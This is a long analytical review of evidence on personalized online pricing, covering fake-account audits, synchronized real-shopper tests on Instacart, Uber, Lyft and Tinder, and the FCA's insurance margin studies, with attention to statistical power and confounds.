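A fake account may not change the price it is shown, even if the seller would use the trait it imitates. In 2012, Mikians and several of the same colleagues pointed out that advertising networks track people across sites but don't sell hotel rooms or headphones, while large shops sell things but don't track people elsewhere. A week of visiting loan sites can therefore affect a hotel price only if someone passes that information to the seller. Real financial distress also leaves traces that a script can't forge, such as a missed payment in a credit file under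 a real name and address. The seller's system may also react only to a combination of signals, such as a loan-site history and an old phone.

The tester can partly check whether the browsing history has been recorded. If the accounts that visited loan sites start seeing loan adverts on other sites, at least one advertising network has recorded those visits, but this doesn't prove that the hotel site has.

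### Rich and poor browsers

In the 2012 study *Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet*, Mikians and colleagues followed 600 products from 200 online sellers over 20 days. To test the effect of apparent wealth, they trained one browser profile on luxury sites and another on discount and price comparison sites. Each profile browsed only in the mornings for seven days, with random pauses averaging two minutes.

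The two profiles got the same prices but different search results. On average, the headphones Google suggested to the affluent profile cost four times as much as those it suggested to the budget profile. On the travel site Cheaptickets, the top ten hotels shown to the affluent profile were about 15% more expensive. Both results look like price steering. However, the researchers had no twin profiles, and two years later Hannak and colleagues found that Cheaptickets listed hotels in a partly random order. Some of the gap may therefore have been noise.

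They also found price differences that had nothing to do with the trained histories:

- **Location.** Kindle e-books on Amazon cost up to 166% more in some countries than in New York. At Staples, 15 of 29 products varied in price within Massachusetts, by up to 11%, and were dearer outside the big cities.
- **The previous website.** The office supplier Shoplet charged 23% less on average when the customer arrived through the price comparison site Nextag.
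- **Device.** Eight combinations of browser and operating system made no difference to any price.

The study showed that prices differ, but the researchers did not call the differences between locations price discrimination, because licensing costs, delivery or local competition could explain them. The Shoplet discount is better evidence that a price depends on who the buyer is, because shoppers who arrive from a comparison site are probably sensitive to price. In 2013 Mikians and colleagues tested the affluent and budget profiles again, on shops whose prices they already knew to vary, and still found no price differences between the two.

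### Real users and fake ones

Hannak and colleagues combined real accounts with fake ones. They paid 300 people a dollar each to run searches through the researchers' server. Each time a participant searched, the server sent the same search from two blank browsers at the same moment. Differences between the two blank browsers' results measured noise, and any larger difference between the participant's results and a blank browser's indicated personalization.

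On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. On sites where inconsistent prices were more common, real users saw higher prices on average than the blank browsers did. One person saw a hotel listed at $633 when both blank browsers showed it at $565. Depending on the site, between 2% and 12% of users saw unusually many price differences, and many of them saw personalized results on several sites. The researchers could not work out what these users had in common, and location, browser and operating system did not explain the pattern.

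The fake accounts were meant to find causes. Each differed in browser, operating system, login status, clicks or purchases. To create purchase histories, the researchers reserved hotel rooms that required no payment until arrival, at an average of $329 a night for the big spenders and $108 for the thrifty, and later cancelled them. Most of the tests found nothing. The exceptions were:

| Site | Trait | Result |
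|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets, Orbitz | Logged in as a member | About 5% of hotels had different prices, $12 lower on average |
| Travelocity | Apple mobile device | About 5% of hotels were cheaper, by about $15 |
| Home Depot | Mobile browser | Dearer products in the results; Android prices differed on 6% of products, by about $0.41 |
| Priceline | Past clicks and bookings | Different order of hotels, unrelated to price |

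Results from Expedia and Hotels.com nearly misled the researchers. On Expedia, an account and its twin never got the same results, yet each matched other accounts that had nothing in common with it. For example, a Chrome account matched a Firefox account but not another Chrome account. The researchers suspected that the site was sorting visitors into random groups, and confirmed it with an account that deleted its cookies after every search and landed in a new random group each time. Two of the three groups saw more expensive hotels near the top of the page. Without twins, the researchers could easily have reported that Expedia steered people toward different hotels based on their browser.

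This study went further than earlier ones by establishing that some sites vary prices by the buyer's membership and type of phone. Orbitz confirmed its members' discounts, and Expedia confirmed its experiments. Neither membership nor phone type is a vulnerability, and both of the larger price differences were discounts. The thrifty and extravagant accounts got the same prices, although a seller could use booking history to estimate willingness to pay.

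### Does the device change the price?

A website can recognize a device by its fingerprint, the combination of its screen size, language, browser version and similar details. A fingerprint might also be a clue to the owner's wealth. Hupperich and colleagues collected 332 real fingerprints and made a scripted browser imitate each one on four hotel sites and the Avis car rental site. Only about 1% of the more than 4.37 million price records they collected involved a price that differed with the fingerprint.

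The researchers then applied a Friedman test, which ranks the fingerprints by price within each hotel and checks whether some consistently rank higher. They ran one test for each of the 11 combinations of site and country, and ten were significant. Most of the differences, however, were below one euro and may have come from currency conversion or rounding. A larger gap appeared on Hotels.com in searches from France, where one fingerprint had a median price of €80 and all the others had €74. With hundreds of hotels in the data, a consistent difference of a few cents is enough for statistical significance, so a tester should report the size of a gap as well as its *p*-value.

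To find out which details mattered, the researchers built hybrid fingerprints, changing one feature at a time from a low-price device's to a high-price device's. Language settings appeared in about a third of the price changes. Switching from American English to German changed prices by an average of 9%. Switching from an old Android phone to a Windows computer changed them by 17%, but this switch accounted for only 0.1% of cases. The researchers concluded that three of the hotel sites adjusted prices by country and that none did so systematically by device. They therefore found evidence only that prices depend on the buyer's location, and this may reflect differences between national markets.

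### Airline tickets

*Crying Wolf?*, by Vissers, Nikiforakis and colleagues, tested the suspicion that airlines raise fares for returning visitors. For 21 days in early 2014, 66 user profiles searched 25 airlines' websites twice a day from New York and from Leuven in Belgium, making more than 130,000 searches in total. The profiles differed in browser, cookie settings and browsing history, which could suggest an affluent or a thrifty shopper, or be full of flight comparison sites.

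The researchers found no systematic discrimination, but they did find several things that resemble it:

- Ryanair's fares differed between profiles in one of 42 rounds of searches. Every profile with the higher fare had searched before every profile with the lower one, so the fare had probably dropped in the middle of the round.
- KLM flights disappeared from the results and came back in searches about a minute apart.
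- American Airlines charged about 19% more on its Argentinian website, because Argentina had introduced a 20% tax on card purchases.
- United's fare was up to $68 higher from Belgium than from the United States for the first 15 days, but near the end of the test the Belgian fare fell below the American one several times.

The profiles at each location searched one after another because the researchers worried that simultaneous requests would overload the airlines' servers. The staggered searches made the Ryanair drop harder to interpret and added noise that could hide a small effect.

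Azzolina, Razza and colleagues (2021) studied the same question in *Price Discrimination in the Online Airline Market*. Over six weeks, they collected fares from Alitalia, Ryanair and Lufthansa four times a day, using four combinations of device and browser. As an extra control, they compared these fares with those in Amadeus, a booking system for travel agents whose prices did not depend on the customer's device. They found no evidence that the airlines used customers' data against them.

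The airline studies are reasonable evidence against crude forms of personalization, such as a surcharge for Mac users, but much weaker evidence about exploitation. Vissers and colleagues looked only for flights leaving 45 to 66 days later, so none of their simulated travellers needed to fly soon. Azzolina and colleagues also collected fares close to departure, but their four profiles searched equally late and differed only in their devices. An audit for exploitation would need to test whether a person who seems desperate pays more for the same last-minute seat than one who doesn't.

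Only the thrifty test accounts in these studies come close to representing vulnerable consumers, and someone who reads discount sites may just like bargains. No study gave an account signs of urgency, confusion or debt. The published tests with fake accounts therefore provide no evidence about whether prices vary with vulnerability or whether such variation harms vulnerable people.

### AI agents as test shoppers

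Few audits of prices with fake accounts date from 2025 or 2026, and the main results for shops and hotels come from data that researchers collected between 2012 and 2016. In the best-known recent price test, the US advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and its partners used 437 real shoppers to check prices on Instacart. The YouTuber Chris Parr tried fake identities, and *Want a Fair Price?* (Economic Liberties, 2026) reports that his video about saving $8,793 by tricking pricing algorithms has had more than 1.3 million views. The amount saved can't show which trait lowered a price, or whether any did, unless a matched shopper checked the same prices at the same moment.

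Test methods have improved more than the evidence on prices. In older tests, fake accounts follow a script, so their behaviour is monotonous and perhaps easy to recognize. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead let the language model GPT-4o decide what each account would do. They ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days in November 2024 and recorded which posts the accounts saw. They gave each of 14 invented personalities to 80 accounts. For each personality, they changed the apparent age of 20 accounts, the gender of another 20 and the location of another 20, and left the last 20 unchanged.

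This separates how an account behaves from what the platform can see about it. If π is the behaviour, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are two values of a visible trait, and *Y* is what the platform shows, the researchers estimate

Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π],

the average change in *Y* when the trait changes and the behaviour doesn't. A pricing audit could use the same formula with *Y* as the price. The design suits traits such as age. Hesitation is itself a behaviour, so a tester interested in confused customers would have to reverse the design, varying the behaviour and keeping the visible profile the same.

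Averaged over all 14 personalities, changing a trait made almost no difference to what X showed. Within single personalities, significant effects were about twice as common as chance would predict, and they went in both directions. A price test could miss effects that cancel out in this way. A seller might raise prices for rushed customers with expensive phones and cut them for rushed customers with cheap ones, and a test that pooled the two groups would find no effect of rushing. But testing subgroups takes more accounts. With 20 accounts per group and a noise level of 7%, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 6% or more.

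AI agents also don't yet imitate shoppers accurately. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and then had AI agents with the same personal profiles repeat the tasks. The agents were good at matching whether a person bought something, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. An agent posing as an indebted parent may therefore build up a plausible shopping history that differs from a real indebted parent's in details that a pricing system trained on millions of real customers might rely on.

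### What fake accounts can't reach

Sellers try to block automated visitors, so testers try to make their visits look human. Hannak and colleagues spaced their searches a minute apart. Morosini and colleagues added random delays, created accounts gradually and gave each one an internet address that matched its supposed location. X still locked some accounts until they passed an email check. These precautions make it harder to control noise, which is easier with identical timing and one network. Locks can also bias the results if they affect one group more than the other, for example because hesitant accounts look more like bots. A site that recognizes a bot might also show it the standard price, leading the tester to conclude wrongly that everyone gets that price.

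Many personalized prices depend on past purchases, which cost money to fake. Hannak and colleagues could create hotel booking histories by reserving and cancelling rooms, but they gave up on purchase histories at ordinary shops because they would have had to buy and return goods. Suppose a ride app raises a customer's fare after every accepted ride, as Ahmed and colleagues' simulated sellers raised their margins after each sale. New accounts would all get the same fare, so a test that used only new accounts would find nothing. To reveal the rule, a tester might have to take ten $40 rides with each of 31 accounts, which would cost $12,400. Detecting a 2% gap would take 193 accounts, and the rides would cost $77,200.

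Logging in can also affect the price, as the members' prices at Cheaptickets and Orbitz show. An account on a ride or delivery app usually needs a working phone number and a payment card. A tester can set up a few such accounts, but setting up 386, enough for two groups of 193, would take considerable work.

### Legal risk

Websites' terms of service commonly forbid fake accounts and automated requests. American researchers feared that breaking these terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Two of Hannak's co-authors, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, were among the plaintiffs who challenged the law in *Sandvig v. Barr*. In 2020 a federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the act, and dismissed the case because the researchers' plans were not criminal under it.

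The court was interpreting one criminal law, so Morosini and colleagues are too broad in describing the decision as allowing researchers to break platforms' terms for research. A company can still close the accounts, block the tester or sue for breach of contract, and a district court's reading doesn't bind other courts or apply abroad. Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic before relying on the decision, which seems wise.

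Testing lenders is riskier because false details on a credit application can be a crime, regardless of the website's terms. A tester therefore can't safely invent a borrower with missed payments and apply for a loan, which largely rules out fake accounts in one of the markets where financial distress matters most. Testers also have to avoid harming businesses. Hannak and colleagues reserved at most one room per hotel, at least a month ahead, and cancelled every booking.

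### Why finding nothing proves little

Hannak and colleagues write that their method can identify personalization but cannot rule it out, because a site might use a trait they did not test. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* suggests that personalized coupons, which don't appear in list prices, may partly explain why researchers have found so few personalized prices.

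As a rough example, suppose a hotel site charges indebted customers 5% more, and a tester uses enough fake accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting that markup if it is visible to the test. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the hotel site receives the accounts' loan-site history, and a 50% chance that the markup appears in the listed price rather than in coupons that indebted customers don't get. The markup is then visible to the test only 15% of the time. With a 5% false-alarm rate when it isn't visible, the chance of a significant result is 0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 5%, or about 16%.

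Someone who thought the markup was as likely as not before the test should still put its probability at about 47% after the test finds nothing. If the history were certain to register and the markup certain to appear in the listed price, the same result would lower the probability to 17%. The 30% and 50% are invented, but a tester who can't justify higher figures learns little from finding nothing.

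A null result is more useful when the tester reports what it rules out. With 31 accounts per group, noise of 7% and identical average prices, the 95% confidence interval for the price gap runs from 3.5% cheaper to 3.5% more expensive. On a $200 room, the indebted accounts could still be paying up to $7 more. The tester can claim that this site, during that week, did not add more than about $7 to the listed price for accounts with this browsing history. A significant result from a randomized test with twin accounts needs fewer qualifications, because only the trait, chance or a flaw in the setup could have caused the gap.

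## What do tests with real shoppers show?

In a synchronized shopper test, many real customers look up the same item at the same moment and send what they see to a researcher, who compares the prices. The seller already has data on these customers that a tester can't easily fake. For someone who has used a ride app for six years, that data includes hundreds of trips, a payment card, a rating, and a record of every fare accepted or refused.

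Tests with real shoppers give the tester less control than tests with fake accounts. A tester can randomly choose which fake accounts visit loan sites, but can't assign a volunteer an age or a debt. If older volunteers pay more, the reason may be their age, or they may have used the app for longer or live in a richer suburb. Volunteers also choose to take part, and people who answer a consumer group's email and join a video call on time are probably not the ones who struggle at the checkout.

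### Groceries on Instacart

In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the non-profit journalism organization More Perfect Union ran five of these tests on Instacart, covering three Safeway stores and two Targets. In four of them, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, where researchers helped them put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. The volunteers sent in screenshots and answered questions about themselves, but didn't buy anything. For the fifth test, a group gathered in a conference room in Washington, D.C., about a mile from the store, and the results looked no different.

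Of the 437 people who took part, only 193 produced usable records. Some didn't want to open an account. Others missed an item, chose the wrong size of cereal box or picked the wrong store.

Seventy-four percent of the items had more than one price. One Safeway in Washington offered the same dozen eggs at $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 and $4.79. On items with several prices, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and on a few it was 23% above. Over a whole basket, the gap averaged about 7%.

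At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every volunteer fell into one of seven groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. About a quarter were in the group with the lowest basket total, $81.24, and 5% were in the group with the highest, $86.78.

The researchers then compared average prices by the volunteers' age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart to see whether these explained who paid more. They also fitted regressions, which estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. The researchers asked about past Instacart use only in the two Target tests, so that result is based on fewer people.

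Instacart says the volunteers had encountered random price tests. It says the software grouped customers at random, by product category and store, and temporarily showed some a slightly higher price than before and others a slightly lower one. It also says that neither it nor its retailers used personal, demographic or behavioural data to set these prices. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation on the study, contrasts this with patents for the pricing software, which mention purchase history, age and household income. Instacart replied that the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality".

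The data fit Instacart's account, with one qualification. If the software had drawn a new group for each product category, a basket spanning three categories with three price levels each could have had 27 price combinations. Gardner and Gedye count only four to eight price groups per store, so a shopper in a high-priced group probably stayed in it for most of the basket. There were exceptions within baskets, though, as one volunteer with the cheapest basket still saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

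Groundwork Collaborative multiplied the 7% gap by Instacart's own estimate of a four-person household's yearly grocery bill, $17,424, and got about $1,200 a year. Instacart calls this completely wrong because the tests were short and the basket was not typical. The $1,200 figure compares a household that always lands in the most expensive group with one that always lands in the cheapest. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, about 63% of volunteers saw a total of $84.43 or $84.81, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. The average basket there cost about 2% more than the cheapest, which would be about $340 a year on the same budget. If the store would otherwise have charged everyone a price in the middle, the average loss would be close to zero.

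The same uncertainty affects the finding that 92% of volunteers at a Seattle Safeway saw a basket more expensive than the cheapest one. Instacart had said that most customers see the standard price, and both statements could be true. For a box of crackers in that store, 62% of volunteers saw the highest price, $4.89. If that was the standard price, the other 38% were getting a temporary discount. Confirming this would require knowing the price before the test.

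Instacart ended all item price tests on 22 December 2025. It had offered them to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they had affected, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Instacart confirmed to Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands may still test promotions and discounts on individual shoppers (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). It had already told the researchers that brands may use behavioural data to decide on discounts, so the practice most likely to involve personal data continues.

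The study firmly establishes the first of the four claims, that prices differed. It doesn't support the second, that they differed because of who the buyer was, so it doesn't support the third either, that they tracked a vulnerability. A random price test can still hurt a poor family assigned to the group charged the most, but a poor family is no more likely than any other to be put in that group.

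### Rides with Uber and Lyft

Consumer Reports took the same approach to ride-hailing in March and April 2026. It recruited 174 volunteers, who checked fares without booking on 30 routes in 17 states, 15 on each app. They generally checked within six minutes of one another, and often within the same minute. A smaller group met in person in Portland, Oregon, and bought rides.

All 30 routes had at least two groups of prices 5% or more apart. The median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4%. On an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City, about half of the 55 volunteers would have paid roughly $40, while seven would have paid less than $31 and six between about $50 and $65.

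These are prices after discounts, which created much of the spread. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded a fare for the same Uber ride at 5:47 p.m. Before discounts, the fares were about $55, $57, $58 or $60, a spread of about 9%. Thirteen volunteers got a discount, and final fares ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a spread of 38%. In Atlanta, 37 volunteers checked a five-mile Lyft ride in the same minute and saw a starting fare of either about $13 or $14.99. After discounts, the fares offered ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

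Both companies acknowledge personalizing discounts, so the second claim holds for those. They deny personalizing base fares. Consumer Reports doesn't dispute that denial and questions only whether market forces explain all of the differences.

### Could the market explain the gaps?

Uber argues that the volunteers were pricing different trips, because a trip is defined by the moment of the request as well as by its route. The companies raise three objections to the method:

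- **Timing.** Fares can change within seconds, but a screenshot shows only the minute. The app also holds a fare for a while once it has shown it. Two screenshots stamped 5:47 may therefore contain fares from different moments.
- **Location.** Two phones lying side by side can report positions up to 32 feet apart, which may change the route or the driver's journey to the pickup.
- **Observer effect.** Dozens of people asking for one ride may look like a jump in demand and raise the fare for whoever asks last.

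Uber adds that the gap between the highest and lowest prices depends heavily on outliers. In the data it received, more than 80% of fares before discounts were within 5% of the median for their route. When CBS News ran its own comparison, Uber said the results seemed to confirm that trips requested at about the same time cost about the same.

Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the 2014 study of shopping sites with Hannak, doubts that a few dozen people could change fares much outside rush hour or a busy airport. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School told Consumer Reports that its test design had controlled for time, supply and demand. Sherman overstates this, since the magazine lists driver supply, traffic, routing and the precision of riders' locations among the factors it did not control for.

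A better reply to the claim that fares shift with every second and every few feet is that volunteers often saw the same price. In New York, 17 of 29 people got a fare between $47.94 and $47.96 for one trip. But a market update partway through the test, a random price test or personalization could each explain why most people got the same fare and the rest got a different one.

Comparing the same volunteers' fares across several routes could narrow this down. If half the volunteers saw a higher fare on each of ten routes purely by chance, each volunteer would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing it all ten times, so probably none of 55 volunteers would. If five did, the price would almost certainly depend on the account. That still wouldn't show that it depended on a trait of the rider, because Instacart seems to have assigned accounts to price groups at random. The magazine's article includes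 neither this comparison nor a test of fares against riders' age, income or other traits.

Princeton University's *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes a study of Uber in which a browser extension runs scheduled fare searches on each volunteer's own account for up to three weeks, without booking any rides. Volunteers must have taken at least five rides in the past year. They then upload the data Uber holds on them, including past trips and ratings, and receive $10 for it through the research platform Prolific, according to Princeton University's *Adult Consent Form* (2026). The searches can show whether some accounts keep getting higher fares, and the uploaded data may show what those accounts have in common. The team has not yet published results. Because the searches run on a schedule in a desktop browser, they won't capture how the app treats someone stranded late at night with a low phone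 battery.

### The correction

On 25 June 2026, Uber told Consumer Reports that it had used the anonymized test data to re-identify volunteers and the prices it had quoted them, and had found three errors. One volunteer had selected a different place with the same name, another had typed a wrong address, and a third had recorded five fares with the app set to Uber Reserve, which takes bookings in advance and usually costs more. After Consumer Reports removed these prices, the median gap fell from 49.8% to 42.4%, and the share of discounts it judged fake rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

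Seven of the hundreds of fares had moved the headline figure by more than seven percentage points, which supports Uber's complaint about outliers. The finding that fares varied on every route still held.

The episode also shows that removing names is weak protection for volunteers' privacy when the company being tested logs every request. Nine days earlier, Uber had written that it could not match the data it had received with its own databases, but by 25 June it had made the match. A research team should warn volunteers of this risk before they take part, especially if it plans to ask about debts or illness.

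If Uber can trace a quoted fare back to the request behind it, it can also see what differed between a $55 fare and a $60 one. The company calls the factors behind its prices "sensitive intellectual property", and Wilson complains that neither firm allows independent audits. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) includes Uber, Lyft and Instacart among nine companies that the FTC has ordered to explain how they set prices.

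### Fictitious discounts

A fictitious discount is a reduction from a price that the seller does not charge. On one Florida route, a volunteer named Tessa saw a fare of $82.08 crossed out and replaced with $65.95. Another volunteer, Chuck, saw $65.95 with no discount, and 40 other people got fares between $65.93 and $65.99. Consumer Reports concluded that 12.4% of all the discounts in its tests were fictitious, including Tessa's.

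According to Uber, the magazine counted a discount as fake if the reduced fare was still above the median undiscounted fare for the route. Suppose the median is $10, and a rider who would have paid $12 because of conditions at that moment gets $1 off. The rider saves a dollar, but under the rule the discount counts as fake because $11 is still above the median. This criticism is fair, and some real discounts probably failed the test.

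Market conditions don't explain the results on a short trip in Miami. Of the 24 riders promised a discount, 19 ended up within a dollar of $14.95, a fare that another rider saw with no promotion. If market conditions had pushed up these riders' original fares, it would be a strange coincidence for so many of their discounts to bring them back to about the same price. Keith Chen, Uber's former head of economic research, told the magazine that its data did reveal a baseline price.

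Uber's second answer fits Tessa's case. Her screen showed the banner "Fares lower than usual", and Uber says a crossed-out price beside this banner is a comparison with past fares, not a discount. Few riders are likely to make that distinction.

On Instacart, every volunteer could buy a bottle of ketchup from one Washington Safeway for $4.99, but the crossed-out price beside it was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the shopper.

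Tessa and Chuck would have paid the same fare, so a test that compares only final prices would find nothing wrong. Any harm would come from riders misjudging how good the deal is. A rider who believes she is saving $16 has less reason to open a second app, and the economist Mark Tremblay points out that most riders have little idea what a given trip should cost. A company could learn which customers respond to crossed-out prices and show them to those people more often. Neither study tested who saw crossed-out prices, so an auditor looking for confused buyers should record both the crossed-out price and the final price for each person.

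### How large a markup could these tests miss?

The sample-size formula used for fake accounts can also be rearranged to give the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. That gap depends on the noise and on how many volunteers are vulnerable. The basket totals in North Canton have a standard deviation of about 2.5%. For the Kansas City ride, it is about 15% if everyone outside the two extremes paid around $40.

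| Test | Noise | Smallest gap if 1 in 4 volunteers is vulnerable | Smallest gap if 1 in 20 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart, 193 shoppers, $86 basket | 2.5% | 1.2% ($1) | 2.3% ($2) |
| Lyft in Kansas City, 55 riders, $40 fare | 15% | 13% ($5) | 25% ($10) |

These are rough estimates, and the last one depends on just three vulnerable riders, but the two tests clearly differ in power. The Instacart test would very likely have detected an average markup of 3% for low-income shoppers. The test on the Lyft route would probably have missed a $4 markup for everyone in distress, but a $15 markup like the one Anna faced at the airport would have stood out.

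The ride test could detect smaller price gaps with the same 55 volunteers if each of them priced 15 routes. If the noise were independent from one route to the next, comparing the volunteers' averages would cut the smallest detectable gap from about $5 to less than $2.

A test that can detect a link between prices and income can still miss exploitation. Suppose a grocery app charged 5% more to the one in ten low-income shoppers who had fallen behind on their bills. Low-income shoppers as a group would pay an average of 0.5% more, and the Instacart test would not detect the difference. To find the markup, researchers would have to ask volunteers about missed payments and compare the prices offered to those who had missed some and those who hadn't.

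Two other features of the tests make vulnerable people harder to find. Of the 437 Instacart volunteers, 244 dropped out of the analysis, some of them because they struggled with the account, the shopping or the screenshots. The researchers also acknowledge that everyone in their sample had fairly good digital skills. The people a confusing price display would hurt most were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data.

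The second is that volunteers have real histories but aren't shopping in a real emergency. Someone checking a fare on schedule for a consumer magazine doesn't need the ride, and may open the app once when a stranded passenger would open it five times in ten minutes. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about the effect of urgency, however many people take part.

### Places, phones and batteries

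Volunteers can also help researchers decide where to look. In early 2013, Mikians and colleagues gave 340 people in 18 countries a browser extension called $heriff. When a user highlighted a price, the extension sent the page's address to 14 computers around the world, which loaded the same page and sent back the price. The users made 1,500 requests covering 600 websites. The researchers then checked up to 100 products a day for a week at each of 21 retailers where prices seemed to vary.

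At most of these shops, prices differed by 10% to 30% between locations. Some cheap products cost three times as much in one place as in another. Prices were generally highest in Finland and tended to be lower in the United States and Brazil. Prices also varied within the United States, where one home improvement shop charged more for many products in New York than in Chicago. Retailers often multiplied the price by a fixed factor for each place, which suggests a deliberate rule.

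The researchers allowed for exchange rates and checked by hand for taxes and shipping. But they compared prices shown to computers in different places, without using the volunteers' own accounts, so they could not link a price to a person. The comparison supports the first claim and, if location counts as part of who a buyer is, a weak version of the second.

In a 2020 survey by Sun Jinyun of Fudan University in Shanghai, more than 20 business students took rides on several ride-hailing apps in five Chinese cities, at different distances and times of day. The Fudan University School of Management's *Is Ride-hailing Apps really the Better Idea?* reports that they gathered 836 records, 98.2% of them valid. The apps were more likely to recommend roomier cars to iPhone users, according to KrASIA's *Researchers took over 800 trips using Chinese ride-hailing apps*. On Didi, the largest of these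 apps, iPhone users got an average discount of 2.07 yuan, compared with 4.12 yuan for everyone else.

This points to the second claim, and the pattern combines price steering with targeted discounts, which a comparison of list fares would miss. The evidence is weaker than a randomized test, because students who own iPhones may also ride more often or at busier times, and frequent riders may get fewer discounts whatever phone they own. Owning an iPhone is also a sign of money rather than need, so if Didi did use phone type, the riders who lost were probably better off than those who gained.

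A low battery is a better sign of need, but the evidence that it affects prices is the thinnest. A Belgian newspaper reported in 2023 that Uber charged more when a phone's battery was low, but ordinary variation in fares could have produced the difference. In Phoenix, people requesting fares in the same minute saw starting fares up to 9% apart. If four-fifths of fares fall within 5% of the median, as Uber says, the standard deviation is about 4%, and a reliable test for a 5% battery surcharge would need at least ten phones in each group. A comparison of one or two pairs of phones cannot establish any of the four claims about people. Uber repeated in 2026 that it doesn't use battery level or phone model to set prices.

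Battery level is also one of the few vulnerability signals that a tester can randomize on real accounts. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, could run their phones down to 5% before the test while the other half charged theirs fully, and the groups could swap on another day. Each account would keep its true history, and the only systematic difference between the groups would be battery level. Nobody has yet published a large-scale test of this kind.

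### Tinder's prices by age

Tests of the dating app Tinder provide the clearest evidence from real shoppers that a price depended on who the buyer was. In 2020 the Australian consumer group Choice asked 60 people what price the app showed them for Tinder Plus, a paid subscription. On average, it quoted people over 30 more than twice as much as younger people. The British consumer group Which? (2022) repeated the test with 199 people because 60 were too few to test any trait except age.

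Consumers International (2022) and the Mozilla Foundation then used the method in New Zealand, the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea, India and Brazil. Between May and September 2021 they recruited 96 mystery shoppers in each country. According to Silicon Canals, they chose equal numbers of men and women, of gay and straight people, and of people aged 18 to 29, 30 to 49 and over 50. Like randomization, these quotas help separate the effects of different traits. In a sample of volunteers without quotas, the older people might mostly be men, and nobody could tell an age effect from a gender effect.

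Tinder's prices were on average 65.3% higher for people aged 30 to 49 than for people aged 18 to 29. Older users paid more in all of the six countries except Brazil, according to CHOICE (2022). Tinder had up to 31 different prices in a single country, and its Dutch prices ranged from $4.45 to $25.95, according to the press release quoted in Daring Fireball's *Tinder's Opaque, Unfair Pricing Algorithm Can Charge Users Up to Five-Times More* (2022). Tinder responded that it would stop charging older users more, Deccan Herald reported.

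An effect that large, in several countries, is very unlikely to be noise. The test could have missed smaller effects. If prices within a country had a standard deviation of 40%, comparing 48 gay shoppers with 48 straight ones would reliably detect only gaps of about 23% or more. Age can't explain all the variation in price, since three age groups alone wouldn't produce 31 different prices. The rest might come from location, other personal data or random price tests.

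The Tinder results establish the first two claims but not the third. Being 35 does not in itself make someone vulnerable, and although age could be a proxy for income or loneliness, the shoppers' quotas covered neither. Whether older users lost money under this pricing depends on what Tinder would otherwise have charged. At a single Dutch price of $15, the person quoted $25.95 would have paid about $11 less, and the person quoted $4.45 would have paid $10.55 more.

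## What do company files and transaction records show?

Tests with volunteers miss people in real trouble, but company records include them. For example, an insurer's file on a widow who let her policy renew without reading the letter shows what she paid and how much the insurer expected her to claim. Such files cover millions of sales over many years. Companies rarely publish them, so outsiders have seen them mostly when a regulator or city required companies to share them, or when a customer sued.

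### Adjusting a price for cost and risk

Many of these records concern insurance and credit, where prices have to vary with risk. An auditor therefore estimates the cost of serving each customer, subtracts it from the price, and checks whether the remainder is larger for vulnerable customers.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers and lenders, did this for home and motor insurance. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Interim Report* (2019) defines a customer's margin as

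margin = (premium − expected claims cost) / premium.

If a customer pays £100 and the insurer expects £76 in claims, the margin is 24%. It has to cover staff, marketing and commission as well as profit. The FCA's economists then estimated how margins vary with several characteristics at once, in a regression of the form

margin = *a* + *b* × vulnerable + effects of time with the insurer, age, type of policy, insurer and year.

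Here "vulnerable" is 1 for a vulnerable customer and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the extra margin a vulnerable customer pays compared with a similar customer who isn't vulnerable.

The biggest danger is a missing cost variable. Suppose two policies have expected claims of £60 and £160, and each costs £40 a year to run. An insurer that makes no profit on either charges £100 and £200, so its margins over expected claims are 40% and 20% of the price. If poorer people have cheaper homes and possessions, they will tend to hold the first kind of policy and will seem to be overcharged. Adding expected claims to the regression reduces this error, but other costs may still be missing. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) point out in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* that customers who phone, many of them elderly, cost more to serve than those who go online.

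Auditors can also go wrong by using area averages in place of data about individuals. Suppose an insurer adds 10 points of margin for customers in financial distress, who make up 40% of people in deprived postcodes and 15% elsewhere. Comparing postcodes would show a gap of only 2.5 points. An auditor might make the opposite mistake and conclude that an insurer was charging more for poverty when it was charging everyone in a postcode more because of burglaries.

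### The loyalty penalty in British insurance

The FCA collected policy records for 2014 to 2018 from 24 insurers and intermediaries, covering about 2.2 million home policies and 3.8 million motor policies, many of them over several years. Loyal customers are overrepresented in such data because those who leave quickly drop out, so the FCA reweighted some samples to match the true mix of customers. It also checked whether long-standing customers had high margins only because people on low margins had left, and found no strong evidence of this.

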